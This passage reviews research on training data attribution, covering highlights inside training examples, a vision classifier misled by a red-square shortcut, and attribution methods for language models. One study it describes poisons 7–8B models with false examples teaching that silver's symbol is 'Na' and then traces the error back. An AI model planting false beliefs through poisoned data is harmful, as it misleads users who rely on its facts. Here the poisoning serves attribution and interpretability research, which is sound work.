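Zhou and Shah pointed out that highlights can't mark a word missing from the input, even if its absence decided the prediction. Highlights inside training examples can mark features that the input lacks. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, showed this with a classifier that distinguishes sheep from cows. They added a red square to the training images of sheep but not to the test images, and the classifier then often mistook sheep for cows.

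Grad-CAM, a common method for highlighting parts of images, mainly marked the sheep in a misclassified picture, which doesn't show why the picture was misclassified. The most influential training images showed sheep with red squares, and the highlights in those images fell on the squares.

Bacha and George also tested their highlights on small photographs. They kept only some pixels of an influential training image, trained the model on it for one more step, and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the top 20% of pixels and rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. This is better evidence than highlights that only look plausible, but it measures the effect of further training rather than what the model originally learned.

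### Generative models

For large language models, some tools show both kinds of explanation. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool for OLMo, a model with public training data. The tool highlights words in the prompt using gradients, integrated gradients or deletions, and lists similar documents from the training data. But its "influence tracing" searches for texts with similar embeddings, so the documents may not have influenced the answer.

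Other researchers have highlighted words inside the training documents. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the usual question and ask how learning the model's answer would affect its predictions on the training data. They make two copies of the model, train one to make the answer more probable and the other to make it less probable, and score each token t in a training text by

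|log p_more(t) − log p_less(t)|

A small model trained on Wikipedia wrote that ancient Rome was "centered on the city of Rome". Berdoz and colleagues' method found a training passage with the same phrase and highlighted the phrase. They acknowledge that they haven't established whether the highlighted tokens caused the answer. The highlights also use absolute values, so they don't show whether a token supported or opposed the answer.

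In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) taught models with 7 and 8 billion parameters the false claim that the symbol for silver is "Na", which is the symbol for sodium. They mixed 100 false examples with 900 ordinary ones. Their method compares the gradients of the model's internal representations, and on average about 99% of the ten examples it ranked highest were false. In the one case they show in detail, the highlights inside these examples fell on "Na". Li and colleagues call this token the direct cause of the error, which is plausible, but they didn't retrain the model with the token changed. A text search for "Na" would also have found it.

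Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the words inside a training document matter. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from the documents that stated them. The test questions used a format that didn't occur in those documents.

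Yu and colleagues found that the evidence for a fact sat in a few tokens, while standard influence methods average over the whole document and dilute it. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token the probability p, then

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

Once the model has learned a fact, it may assign a probability of 0.99 to the token that states it. The factor 1 − p then shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth. For the same reason, the training review that the small model above fitted well had little influence left. Yu and colleagues drop this factor by using the log-odds loss on the right.

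In one experiment, 50 documents stated each fact, and other documents imitated the wording of the questions. They measured the share of the 50 correct documents that gradient similarity ranked in its top 50:

| Tokens counted | Usual loss | Log-odds loss |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Ten highest-scoring | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Across six methods and all settings, the two changes together raised this share by 35 to 72 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also retrained a model without the top-ranked documents, using an existing set of facts, to check whether those documents had influenced the answers. Removing the documents ranked highest by gradient similarity lowered accuracy by 7% without the changes and by 23% with them. For EK-FAC, the drops were 30% and 46%. Most of the gain came from the change to the loss, since counting only the top ten tokens changed the results by at most six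 points.

These results cover only single-token answers and facts learned in fine-tuning. BM25, the text search, also did well on the invented facts, because their unusual names made the right documents easy to find. Yu and colleagues didn't highlight words in the question, so they couldn't check whether those highlights matched the important tokens in the training documents. Nobody seems to have repeated Han and colleagues' comparison on a large generative model.
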